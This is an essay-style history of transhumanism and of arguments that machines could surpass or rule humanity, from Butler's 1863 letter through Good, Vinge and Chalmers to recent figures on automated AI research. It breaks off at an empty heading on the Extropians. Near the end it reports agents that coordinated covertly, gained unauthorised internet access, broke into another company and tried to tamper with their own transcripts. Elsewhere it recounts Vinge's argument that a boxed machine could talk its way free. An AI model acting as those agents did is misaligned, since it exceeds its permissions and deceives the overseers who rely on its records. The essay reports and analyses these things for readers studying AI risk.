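# Transhumanism and the fear of a machine-dominated future

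## What transhumanism is, and the first fears of machine rule

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. In cryonics, a well-known example, customers pay a company to freeze their bodies when they die, in the hope that later medicine will revive them. The anthropologist Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, describes a movement that took shape mainly in the United States, has a strong following in Silicon Valley, and holds that the present form of our species is not its last. Its members differ widely about what comes next. Some want longer and healthier lives in recognisable bodies, while others expect minds to move into computers.

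A posthuman is a being descended from humans, or made by them, whose capacities go far beyond any present human's. One example would be a person whose mind ran as a program, a thousand times faster than a brain. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. It would outdo the best scientists, generals and negotiators at their own work, whereas a chess program only plays chess. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Examples include an engineered plague that kills everyone, and a future in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but never again decide anything that matters.

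The wish to remake human beings and the fear of machines have long coexisted. Some transhumanists were among the first to argue at length that superintelligent machines could end humanity. Over the same decades, films gave the public a picture of machine rule. The usual example is Skynet, the military computer of the *Terminator* series. Most of the ideas behind both the wish and the fear are much older than computers. A few British writers and one Czech writer set them out between 1863 and 1957.

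### Butler's war on the machines

Samuel Butler (1835–1902), later a novelist, sailed to New Zealand in 1859 to farm sheep and read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. The American botanist Asa Gray compared machines with species before Butler did, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines that reproduce. In 1860, Gray imagined boats that bred, with the best sorts surviving, simply to explain natural selection. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that a Christchurch newspaper printed under a pseudonym on 13 June 1863, Butler took the comparison literally and asked what it implied.

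The letter begins by tracing the descent of machines. It argues that all machinery descends from a few simple devices, and ultimately from the lever, and that machines have advanced far faster than animals and plants, already reaching the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. Machines also show the signs of descent that naturalists look for. Watches descend from the larger clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks extinct. The knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe is a rudimentary organ, left over from a base broad enough to stand the pipe on a table. Usefulness to people drives the evolution of machines, as natural selection drives that of living things.

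Butler then argues that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", because people keep giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which will serve them as intellect has served us. Eventually, humans will be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He does not expect the machines to be cruel, since they will need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He thinks they will look after us as a sensible farmer looks after livestock, and that we will probably be better off than in our wild state.

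Butler argues that this arrangement will last only until machines can reproduce without us, and that people have an interest in giving them that ability. Machinery already helps to make machinery, and nothing would please our "infatuated race" more than a fertile union between two steam engines. Meanwhile, human dependence grows daily as more people spend their lives tending machines. Butler therefore considers the outcome a matter of time and concludes that humanity should declare "war to the death" at once, destroy every machine and return to its primeval condition. If this is impossible, he argues, people are already slaves to their machines because they cannot do without them.

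Butler's argument is weak as a claim about rival minds. By his own account humans do the selecting, and breeders do not usually breed for a master. The cattle and dogs he compares to machines have been bred for thousands of years without coming near supremacy. His argument about dependence is better, because it requires only that each new machine be worth having and that people become unable to give up machines as a whole. The machines need not be malicious, conscious or even very intelligent. But it does not follow that they would rule, since people cannot do without farming either, and few would say that wheat governs them.

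Oddly, Butler also calls for war on rulers who will treat their subjects kindly. Humanity's loss of supremacy is evidently what troubles him. A fed and contented humanity under "the beneficent rule of the machines" would be an existential catastrophe in the modern sense, and Butler saw, or pretended to see, that this could happen without bloodshed.

Butler soon argued the opposite. In *Lucubratio Ebria*, an 1865 article for the same newspaper, he described machines as extra limbs and argued that people who have ploughs, ships and printing presses differ from their ancestors as one stage of a species differs from another. Both views appear in *Erewhon*, his 1872 satirical novel about a country whose people destroyed their machinery after reading a treatise called "The Book of the Machines". According to the treatise, an observer who knew no science would have denied that the earth, when it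 was a hot, cooling ball, could ever produce anything conscious, so a present-day observer should be slow to deny that machinery could.

In the treatise, Butler also answers the objection that no engine gives birth to another engine. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts his reply that reproduction can be collective. Plants rely on bees, ant colonies leave breeding to specialists, and a complicated machine is more like a city than a single animal. Nearly every machine has been made with the help of other machines. Butler also explains why nobody stops this process. He says machines prey on man's "grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". Because each improvement brings material gain, people put endless labour into making machines "breed better and better", while their own bodies decline from lack of use.

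Commentators still disagree about how much of this Butler meant. In a letter to Charles Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called the theory "obviously absurd" and said he had first worked it out "for mere fun". He explained that the chapters were meant to show how a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd proposition plausible. Their hidden target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion*, a defence of Christianity from 1736. Reviewers had accused Samuel Butler of laughing at Darwin, and his anxiety to deny it may have affected what he wrote in the letter. Even a joke may contain a sound argument, and some readers took this one seriously. The mathematician Alan Turing referred to Butler in 1951 when he considered where thinking machines might lead. In August 1999 Fineman (1999), in *The Book of the Machines (Butler)*, copied out a chapter of *Erewhon* for the mailing list of the Extropians,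 an American transhumanist group.

Other writers of the time had similar ideas to Butler's. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described to a Cambridge discussion club a machine of wheels and bands that could learn by association and build others like itself, so that natural selection would act on its descendants. The paper first appeared in print in 1994. In 1879 the novelist George Eliot wrote a short dialogue in which self-repairing, self-reproducing machines first take the work of the unskilled, then that of the most intellectual, and finally run the planet with no consciousness anywhere on it. Butler thought that Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. *Babbage Meets Darwin* leaves the question open, because Eliot had read Darwin within days of publication, knew the same scientific circles, and could well have reached the idea without Butler.

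### Robots, artificial wombs and a brain in a cylinder

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920 and first staged the following year, brought the fear to the theatre. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the philosopher Bostrom (2005) describes it in one sentence as the dark play that coined "robot" and in which a robot labour force destroys its creators. The title stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, a factory that makes artificial people from a substitute for living matter rather than from metal. "Robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. The factory's manager hopes cheap robots will end poverty and free everyone from toil. Instead, people with nothing to do stop having children, and governments buy robots as soldiers. Then a visitor who pities the robots persuades a scientist at the factory to make some of them more like humans, and these robots lead a revolt that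 leaves one man alive.

Čapek's humans lose control through a series of decisions that each look profitable or kind, much as in *Erewhon*, but his robots rebel after someone makes them more human. The ending also involves the dependence that Butler had described. The robots cannot reproduce, the formula for making them has burned, and they beg the last man to rediscover it. He fails, but two robots fall in love, and he sends them out as a new Adam and Eve, successors the audience may welcome.

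The Cambridge biochemist J. B. S. Haldane started from Butler's fear and tried to answer it in *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (1924), a talk first given to a Cambridge society in February 1923. He recalls a 1915 battle in which the smoke and shell-bursts looked like the protagonists and the men like their servants. He then asks whether Butler was right that man will become "a mere parasite of machinery" and lose mastery of the planet.

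Haldane first asks whether anyone could stop research. He thinks a sufficiently universal protest could, but he does not expect one. He argues that capitalists protect scientists because research makes them money, rival nations are unlikely to give up the advantages it brings, and the Labour Party's programme includes support for it. His reasons explain why no government would answer Butler's earlier call to destroy machines, and his point about rival nations still largely holds a century later.

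Haldane then turns from machines to biology, which he considers the science of the future. He imagines an essay written by a student 150 years later. In it, the first child grown outside the body is born in 1951, France is producing 60,000 such children a year by 1968, and fewer than 30 per cent of English children in the student's own day are "born of woman". A small, selected fraction of men and women supply the eggs and sperm, and each generation improves on the last, with more first-class music and fewer convictions for theft. Haldane mocks the eugenic official who appears in other people's forecasts as a combination of "the policeman, the priest and the procurer", but his imagined society pursues the eugenists' goal by a different method.

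Haldane admits that man armed with science may be like "a baby with a box of matches", that we cannot tell whether humanity will survive its new powers, and that the prospect is hopeful only "if mankind can adjust its morality to its powers". He thinks it can, because science magnifies evils until people can no longer bear them, as the recent war led to the League of Nations. He allows that the lesson might take "another world-war or two". This is a weak reply to Butler, because it assumes that people will survive the catastrophe and learn from it, which is exactly what someone worried about extinction doubts. Haldane partly sees this. He says that if the next war wrecks civilisation, mankind will have to wait a couple of thousand years, a negligible period to a geologist.

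J. D. Bernal took Haldane's ideas about the body further. *Worldly Devils* (McCray, 2015) describes him as an Irish crystallographer and committed Marxist with great faith in rational thought and radical technology. His 1929 book, *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, names three enemies of the rational soul. The first is the physical world, which people should escape by leaving the planet. The second is the flesh. Bernal argues that the brain is what matters in a person, and that a civilised worker's limbs are parasites that take nine-tenths of the energy in the food. Because nerve impulses are electrical, he reasons, surgeons should be able to join nerves to apparatus, and experimenters had already kept a dog's brain alive on a supply of blood. After sixty to 120 years of dancing, poetry and love-making, a person might give up the body and continue as a brain in a short cylinder, with whatever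 eyes, ears and hands the work required.

Bernal argues that once a brain can be wired to a machine, it can be wired to another brain. Minds would then merge into compounds that outlive their members, and synthetic parts could replace the brain cells themselves without breaking the continuity of consciousness. "Normal man is an evolutionary dead end", he writes, and mechanical man carries on the true line of evolution. Bernal himself raises the objection that sufficiently responsive machines outside an unaltered body might do everything the cylinder can. He answers that the altered man is at least better off than a dead one, and that the natural human make-up must sooner or later become the limiting factor. The first answer applies only to the dying, and he offers no evidence for the second.

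In the last chapter, Bernal considers what would become of everyone else and gives the whole scheme "about an even chance", based on his judgement of social forces rather than a calculation. Scientists and those who think like them, perhaps a tenth of the population, might alter themselves and separate from the rest. Their need for outside recruits and helpers and their attachment to the human group would hold them back, but Bernal expects both restraints to weaken with time. There may then be no room for two kinds of human, and "the old mechanism of extinction will come into play": the better organised will reduce the numbers of the others until they are no longer a nuisance. Space travel could allow a milder outcome, in which the new beings leave and the old humanity keeps the earth as "a human zoo", managed too well for its inhabitants to notice.

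Bernal presents this as something that ought to please both sides, and it is hard to tell how ironic he is being. He argues that the risks to humanity and its successors will not shrink as they grow wiser, because "knowing more and wanting more they will dare more". Under his rule for containing artificial life, nobody would allow it to evolve freely except as an experiment. The humans in Bernal's scenario are domesticated, as in Butler's, but their keepers are former humans who made themselves into machines.

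### Huxley and the word

None of these writers used the word "transhumanism". It is usually credited to Julian Huxley, a biologist, the first director-general of UNESCO and the brother of Aldous Huxley, who wrote *Brave New World*. The 2005 text of Bostrom's history quotes the key passage from a 1927 book, while the revised text correctly places it in *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957). The word is older than that essay. In a short 2015 article, the historians Peter Harrison and Joseph Wolyniak traced it to a 1940 paper by the Canadian lawyer and philosopher W. D. Lighthall, and found Huxley using it in a 1951 lecture. Its religious sense came before its technological one, since it goes back to *trasumanar*, "to pass beyond the human", a verb Dante coined in the *Paradiso* for the soul's ascent to God.

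Huxley's essay stays closer to that older sense than its fame suggests. Farman reports that it opens with the claim that, after a thousand million years of evolution, "the universe is becoming conscious of itself" in a few human beings. Huxley gives them the responsibility of helping the rest of the world realise its possibilities. He writes that the species can transcend itself as a whole, where before only individuals had done so here and there, and that transhumanism will mean "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Huxley had speculated elsewhere about machines, space travel and reproductive technology, but in this essay he mentions none of them and looks instead to the "depth and wholeness of the inner life" and to "techniques of spiritual development".

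Huxley was also a eugenicist, and led Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Eugenics aimed to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and it had many supporters on the left as well as the right. Farman places Huxley among mid-century thinkers who combined socialism with evolutionary biology and wanted both social equality and eugenic reform. Eugenics and transhumanism share the belief that humans, having evolved, can take charge of evolution and have a duty to do so. Selective breeding was the only means available in Huxley's youth, and later transhumanists could abandon it while still believing in that duty. But Huxley's 1957 essay contains no breeding programme, and its phrase "man remaining man" is more cautious than anything in Bernal. *Daedalus* is better evidence that transhumanism has roots in eugenics.

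### A shared premise

Butler, Haldane and Bernal all took from Darwin the idea that present humans are a stage in an unfinished process, though Butler and Bernal would have disagreed about almost everything a government might do. Butler asks who will be "man's next successor in the supremacy of the earth" and assumes there will be one. Haldane imagines election placards that promise voters' great-grandchildren a prehensile tail. Bostrom likewise dates the idea's plausibility to the *Origin of Species*.

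Whether people view a machine successor with hope or fear depends on whether they think it is still, in some sense, us. Butler's two newspaper pieces show how easily that view can change, because they draw opposite conclusions from the same facts about ploughs and steam engines. He uses those facts to justify a war when he treats machines as a rival species, and to describe human progress when he treats them as limbs. Bernal's cylinder would be an extension of the body to the brain inside it, but a rival to everyone left on earth.

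The premise is weaker than these writers made it sound. Darwin's theory implies that species change or die out, but not that one species must always be supreme or that the next will be cleverer than the last. Most lineages have ended without a successor. Evolution is also slow, so the theory gives no reason to expect a replacement within a few centuries. Any urgency has to come from technology. Butler argued that machines were developing far faster than animals, and a century later I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge argued that machines could design better machines.

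### A history written from inside

Later readers learned much of this ancestry from Bostrom's history, which has become the standard account. Bostrom was part of the movement himself, and Farman notes that he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. His history still discusses the abuses of eugenics. In the revised text, he writes that left-leaning progressives as well as racists backed eugenics, and that American authorities forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963.

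Bostrom's summaries are slanted. He presents *Daedalus* as a forecast of great benefits, with people made "taller, healthier, and smarter", and leaves out both its opening fear of machines and its closing doubt about survival. He describes Bernal as a writer on space colonies, implants and mental improvement, but omits the zoo and the extinction. His passage on dangerous automata runs from the golem of Jewish legend through *Frankenstein* to *R.U.R.* and skips Butler. Someone who knew these authors only from Bostrom would think early transhumanist thought was more optimistic than it was, and might suppose that the worry about successors came later, from outside the movement.

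Farman disputes two larger points. Bostrom traces transhumanism to the Renaissance and the Enlightenment, and finds it at least as close to the liberal John Stuart Mill as to Nietzsche. Farman grants that transhumanists claim this heritage but sees a break with it. In humanism people make their own history, whereas Julian Huxley's humans are also vehicles for a cosmic process, which later transhumanists were ready to hand over to machines. Farman also disputes the movement's continuity with earlier thinkers. Robert Ettinger, the physics teacher who founded cryonics, revived "transhuman" in a 1972 book that spends several pages on Aldous Huxley and never mentions Julian. Ettinger drew on science fiction and on cybernetics, the post-war theory of feedback in animals and machines. If that is typical, the movement chose some of its ancestors after it existed, and a resemblance between Bernal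 and a modern transhumanist does not show that one learned from the other.

### What counts as an effect on policy

Resemblance is no better as evidence about what governments did. An idea or an image can affect policy by getting officials to discuss something they would otherwise have ignored. It can supply the words and pictures they use, as Čapek's play supplied "robot". It can change what voters or ministers believe. It can also let opponents ridicule a proposal as science fiction instead of answering it.

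The test for each of these is whether the same policy would have come without it. *Daedalus* shares with the American sterilisations the belief that society should choose who becomes a parent, but it cannot have started them, because they began in 1907, sixteen years before Haldane gave the talk. Dates seldom settle the question. Where the idea or the film did come first, one has to look at whether officials were already working on the policy, whether people who had never met the idea were pressing for the same thing, and whether the policy has some feature that only this source could have given it. A politician's own account of being moved by a film is weaker evidence, because people enjoy telling such stories. The answer can also be partial, when the same law would have come anyway, but some years later or under another name.

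## Machines that improve themselves: Turing, Good and Vinge

Butler thought people would keep improving their machines until the machines ruled them. Between 1951 and 1993, a few mathematicians considered what would happen if machines improved themselves. A machine that could do any intellectual work could also design better machines, which could design still better ones. Progress would then get faster and faster, no longer limited by how fast people think. This process is called an intelligence explosion, and most predictions that superintelligence will soon follow human-level AI rest on this argument.

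### Turing and Wiener

In 1951 Alan Turing, who had broken German codes during the war and was then working on computers in Manchester, gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. He expected opposition from intellectuals afraid for their jobs. He also expected the machines to surpass us before long, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

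It is hard to know how seriously Turing meant this. *Irony with a Point*, a 2023 article on Turing, reads the passage as a comment on people's emotional reactions to the project, especially those of worried intellectuals. But Turing returned to the subject in another talk that year, which the computer scientist Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*. If a machine might think more intelligently than we do, Turing asked, "then where should we be?" He thought that even if people stayed in control by turning off the power at strategic moments, the species would feel humbled.

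Turing offered little support for the idea that machines would take control. Clever people often take orders from less clever ones, so greater intelligence does not by itself bring control. The machines he described improve by talking to each other, much as scholars do, and he did not mention machines designing other machines.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, worried even about machines no cleverer than people. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. His counterexample was a draughts program that recorded past games and adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of a position. After ten to twenty hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

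Wiener argued that people might eventually understand everything such a machine did, but only after it had finished, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits a wall before he can stop. He combined this problem with an older danger, that a wish may be granted literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener imagined a learning machine that controlled nuclear weapons and had trained on war games, because nobody could give it experience of real nuclear wars. If the scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. He wrote that when people cannot interfere in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

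Wiener's example of an automated bottle factory is poor. The owner goes bankrupt because the factory has made far too many bottles, but he had six months to check the warehouse. The nuclear example is much better, since a war could be over in minutes. In both cases the remedy is to build machines that people can stop. Wiener doubted that this would work for very intelligent machines, because "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and he gave the example of a Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman master. Here he was closer to Turing, though he too supported his view with an analogy instead of an argument.

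### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a British statistician, had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he produced more than half of the theory for using Colossus, one of the first electronic computers. In the late 1950s IBM asked him to assess the Perceptron, an early network of artificial neurons. He came to think such networks were as likely as ordinary programming to produce an intelligent machine. In a 1959 lecture for IBM, he predicted an "explosion" of machine design that might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race.

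Good published the full statement of his famous argument six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Most of the paper is about how brains might store meaning, and the argument takes up only a few sentences. Its steps are as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
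2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

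Good did not state the fourth step, but without it there is only one improvement. The third step also needs further support, because a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. But if people designed the first such machine, it is within the limit of what people can design, and a better designer should be able to exceed that limit. This reasoning applies only to the first machine. It does not show that the second could improve on itself by as much, or that any of them would want to.

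The documentary maker James Barrat complains that people who quote the argument usually leave out the last clause. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he observes that Good assumed people would not know how to control the machine and would have to ask it. This is an odd safeguard, because if the machine is not docile, nobody should trust its advice on how to control it, and if it is, people already have much of the control they are asking for. The docility condition also applies only to the promise that people can stop inventing, since the explosion would happen whether or not the machine was docile.

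Good nevertheless wanted the machine built quickly. The paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He considered the objection that building a machine with human intelligence is pointless because it is easier to produce human brains by having children. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost. He thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was. He also guessed that the first one would use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are very large neural networks.

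Stanley Kubrick consulted Good for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the computer HAL 9000 kills most of a spaceship's crew. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) says that Good went to Hollywood in 1967 to advise on scientific issues. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name as the film, HAL can think because Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky discovered how to grow neural networks automatically. Neither source suggests that Good proposed having HAL kill the crew.

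Good later changed his mind about whether the machine would help humanity survive. In 1998 he wrote a short biography of himself, in the third person, for an award ceremony, but nobody read it out. Barrat, who was writing a book about the dangers of AI, obtained a copy from Good's assistant. In it Good recalls the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and says he now suspects that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he called people "lemmings". Barrat had good reason to emphasise the note, which gives only one sentence of reasoning. Still, the reversal is clear, and Good could make it without giving up any step of his original argument, because all he had dropped was the expectation that the machine would be docile.

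### Vinge and the Singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, began using the word "Singularity" in print in 1983 to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us. In March 1993 he presented his best-known paper on the idea, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

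Vinge thought Good had seen the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that an ultraintelligent machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He argued that three obvious precautions would fail. If the machine were locked up but thought a million times faster than its jailers, it would have years, by its own clock, to come up with helpful advice that would also set it free. Rules built into its mind would make it less capable than machines without them, which competitors would then build. Laws against such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first.

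Vinge considered human extinction possible but perhaps not the worst outcome. Minds as capable as ours might survive as components in larger systems, each devoted to one task with a single-mindedness that would put a person in a mental hospital. He therefore preferred what he called intelligence amplification, in which people become superhuman by working ever more closely with computers. This is the transhumanist answer to the fear of machines. Vinge admitted that one of his wishes might be to become one of the "benevolent gods".

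Vinge's case against bans goes too far. Competition explains why one country would hesitate to stop alone, but he claimed that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Frightened governments might well agree to inspect one another, and he did not explain why inspection would fail. He also predicted that the human era would end at the Singularity, but if our models of the future break down at that point, we cannot use them to predict this. His evidence for what comes afterwards consists of analogies with animals.

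Vinge described what would happen if his forecast failed. Computer hardware would stop improving early in the twenty-first century because nobody could automate the complicated design work needed for further progress. Machines would be very powerful, but none would "wake up". In effect, he was saying that the intelligence explosion depends on whether machines can do the design work, and how well. The period his forecast covers ends in four years.

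### A growth model

Neither Good nor Vinge stated how much each gain in capability would add to the speed of further gains. A simple equation makes the question exact:

dI/dt = c·I^k

I is capability, t is time in years, and c sets the initial pace. The exponent k measures the returns to improvement. When capability doubles, the speed of progress rises by a factor of 2^k, which is about 1.4 if k is 0.5, exactly 2 if k is 1, and 4 if k is 2. Suppose that I starts at 1 and c is 0.1 a year, so capability initially grows at 10 per cent a year whatever the value of k.

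| k | Capability after t years | Time from 1 to 2 | Time from 50 to 100 | Time from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 8.3 years | 58.6 years | 180 years |
| 1 | e^(0.1t) | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | about 46 years |
| 2 | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 5 years | 0.1 years | 9.9 years |

With k = 2, capability becomes infinite at year 10. These numbers are an illustration, not a prediction, since nobody has measured k for intelligence. They show why people who agree about almost everything else can expect such different futures. All three cases assume that machines improve machines, and they start at the same pace. The first doubling takes between five and eight years in every case, so someone with noisy early data would have trouble telling them apart. The last doubling takes half a century in the slowest case and about five weeks in the fastest.

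In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff imagined a process that fits the case k = 2, in which machines design faster processors and then run on them. If each doubling of speed takes two years of the designers' own thinking time, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years.

Hardly anyone thinks that capability would become infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the same equation and treats the infinity as a sign that the model must fail before that date, as physicists do with similar results. Growth would reach some limit and flatten into an S-curve, perhaps after rising a long way. Ord also points to the generation time, which is the time one system takes to produce the next. If this never falls below three months, for example, at most forty generations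 fit into ten years, and capability stays finite however large each step is. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and a hundredfold rise within a few years would be enough to matter for public policy.

In an earlier survey of such models, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth, so the dispute is largely about whether k is above or below 1. Ord shows what k depends on when AI systems do all the research. More capable systems amount to more researchers, which speeds up discovery, though less than proportionally because researchers duplicate one another's work. The remaining ideas also become harder to find. If λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, then k = 1 + λ − β, and growth is explosive if λ is larger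 than β.

### Chalmers's reconstruction and the objections

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's argument so that critics would have to name the premise they reject. He used "AI" for systems at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for those more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for those as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

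1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each line of the argument is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to create them. Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people could eventually emulate, and that evolution produced intelligence without foresight. For the second, he argued that programmers can usually improve on a method that works. Not all methods can be improved in this way, since sex produces human-level intelligence but people cannot have more intelligent children by getting better at it.

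The third premise is Good's, and it depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious threat to this thesis. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might allow a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even if the series never ended, the total gain would be only about 21 per cent, whereas the growth equation has no ceiling for any value of k.

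Chalmers replied that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design. His example was Turing, whose brain was not so different from an average one, yet who gave us the computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The comparison is weak because Turing drew on the work of many other mathematicians and engineers, and an inventor's fame is a poor measure of how much a little extra ability contributes. The history of research is better evidence, and much of it favours the critics. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that steady progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required ever more researchers. Automation would also supply ever more researchers, so an explosion could still happen if the supply grew faster than the number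 required.

AI researchers also need computing power, because they test ideas by running experiments on costly chips. A million brilliant researchers sharing one computer would spend most of their time waiting for it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether clever thinking can replace experiments. If it can, an explosion in software alone remains possible, but if research needs both in roughly fixed proportions, the shortage of computing power limits how fast AI can improve. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in step with the largest systems, but researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests and might learn to do so more often. Training runs add further delay because they can take three months or more, although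 developers can also keep improving a system after its main training.

Some critics deny that intelligence is a single quantity. People and machines have many abilities, and an average of them may mean little. Chalmers answered by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". His version needs only an ability that helps its possessor create systems with more of that ability, and a link between it and other abilities we care about. Programming might be the first kind and scientific reasoning the second. This avoids the objection but weakens the conclusion, because an explosion in programming ability might do little for the ability to run a country or win a war. Chalmers accepted that it is an open question how far abilities rise together. In practice, the answer may depend on how quickly feedback arrives. An AI system can find out within minutes whether its code runs faster, whereas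 biologists often have to wait for cells to grow.

The objection also causes trouble for the growth model. If capability grows exponentially, its logarithm grows in a straight line, so the same progress has k = 1 on one scale and k = 0 on the other. A claim about k is therefore meaningless unless I is defined. Economists often define it as efficiency, the amount of work a system does with a given amount of computing power, which can at least be measured. But as Ord points out, a model built on efficiency describes an explosion of labour, and does not directly describe machines that think of things no human could.

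Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivation. People might decide not to build such machines, or the machines might decline to build their successors. When he discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power might then get it first. Haldane and Vinge had made the same point about rival nations. Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades.

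### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Until recently nobody could test the argument, because machines did almost no AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told outsiders that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits to over 80 per cent between January 2025 and May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Chan and colleagues, who report these figures, add that the best systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could manage only tasks that take a few seconds. By some tentative extrapolations, they will be able to complete months-long projects by mid-2028.

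So machines now help to design their successors, as Good said they would. It is harder to say how much this speeds up research. If AI finished 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 35 per cent faster, which is valuable but not an explosion. The true effect could be larger, since AI also helps with the remaining work, or smaller, if AI does some work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. OpenAI's GPT-6 still cannot solve some debugging problems from the company's own research that experienced staff can solve in hours or days. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

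The evidence on returns bears more directly on Good's argument. Economists usually define the relevant quantity, r, as the ratio of λ to β. It passes 1 exactly when k does, although the two numbers otherwise differ. Using historical data on progress in three subfields of AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill obtained central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed at that level after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

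Those are large conditions, because the estimates come from a period when humans did the research, and nobody has observed what happens to returns when one company runs the equivalent of millions of top researchers, as might happen in the future. The central figures are also very uncertain, and a true value of r slightly below 1 would mean a temporary boost instead of an explosion. Even so, the estimates count against the confident view that diminishing returns must stop the process. The compute bottleneck now looks like the better objection, because it could hold even if r is well above 1.

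A 2026 incident also provides evidence about docility. OpenAI set about 1,200 AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the transcripts of what they had done. They were quick, numerous and pursuing a task in a way nobody had intended, which is close to what Wiener described in 1960, although they were not superintelligent or redesigning themselves. The incident also bears on Good's hope that the machines would tell us how to control them, since their makers would have used those transcripts to find out what went wrong.

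Until recently, the argument had little visible effect on government. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that Good's article had been largely unappreciated in its day and that later discussion was mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops outside universities. Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, address policymakers directly. Among other things, they want governments to consider making AI companies report how much of their research is automated and how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Without those figures, outsiders cannot estimate r properly. Existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside the companies or do not specify what the companies must disclose.

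## How transhumanists came to fear AI: the Extropians, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Many of the people who first took Good's argument seriously were transhumanists who hoped to see an intelligence explosion. Two of them, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, later made the best-known case against building a superintelligence carelessly, though Yudkowsky had at first wanted to build one as fast as he could.

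### The Extropians

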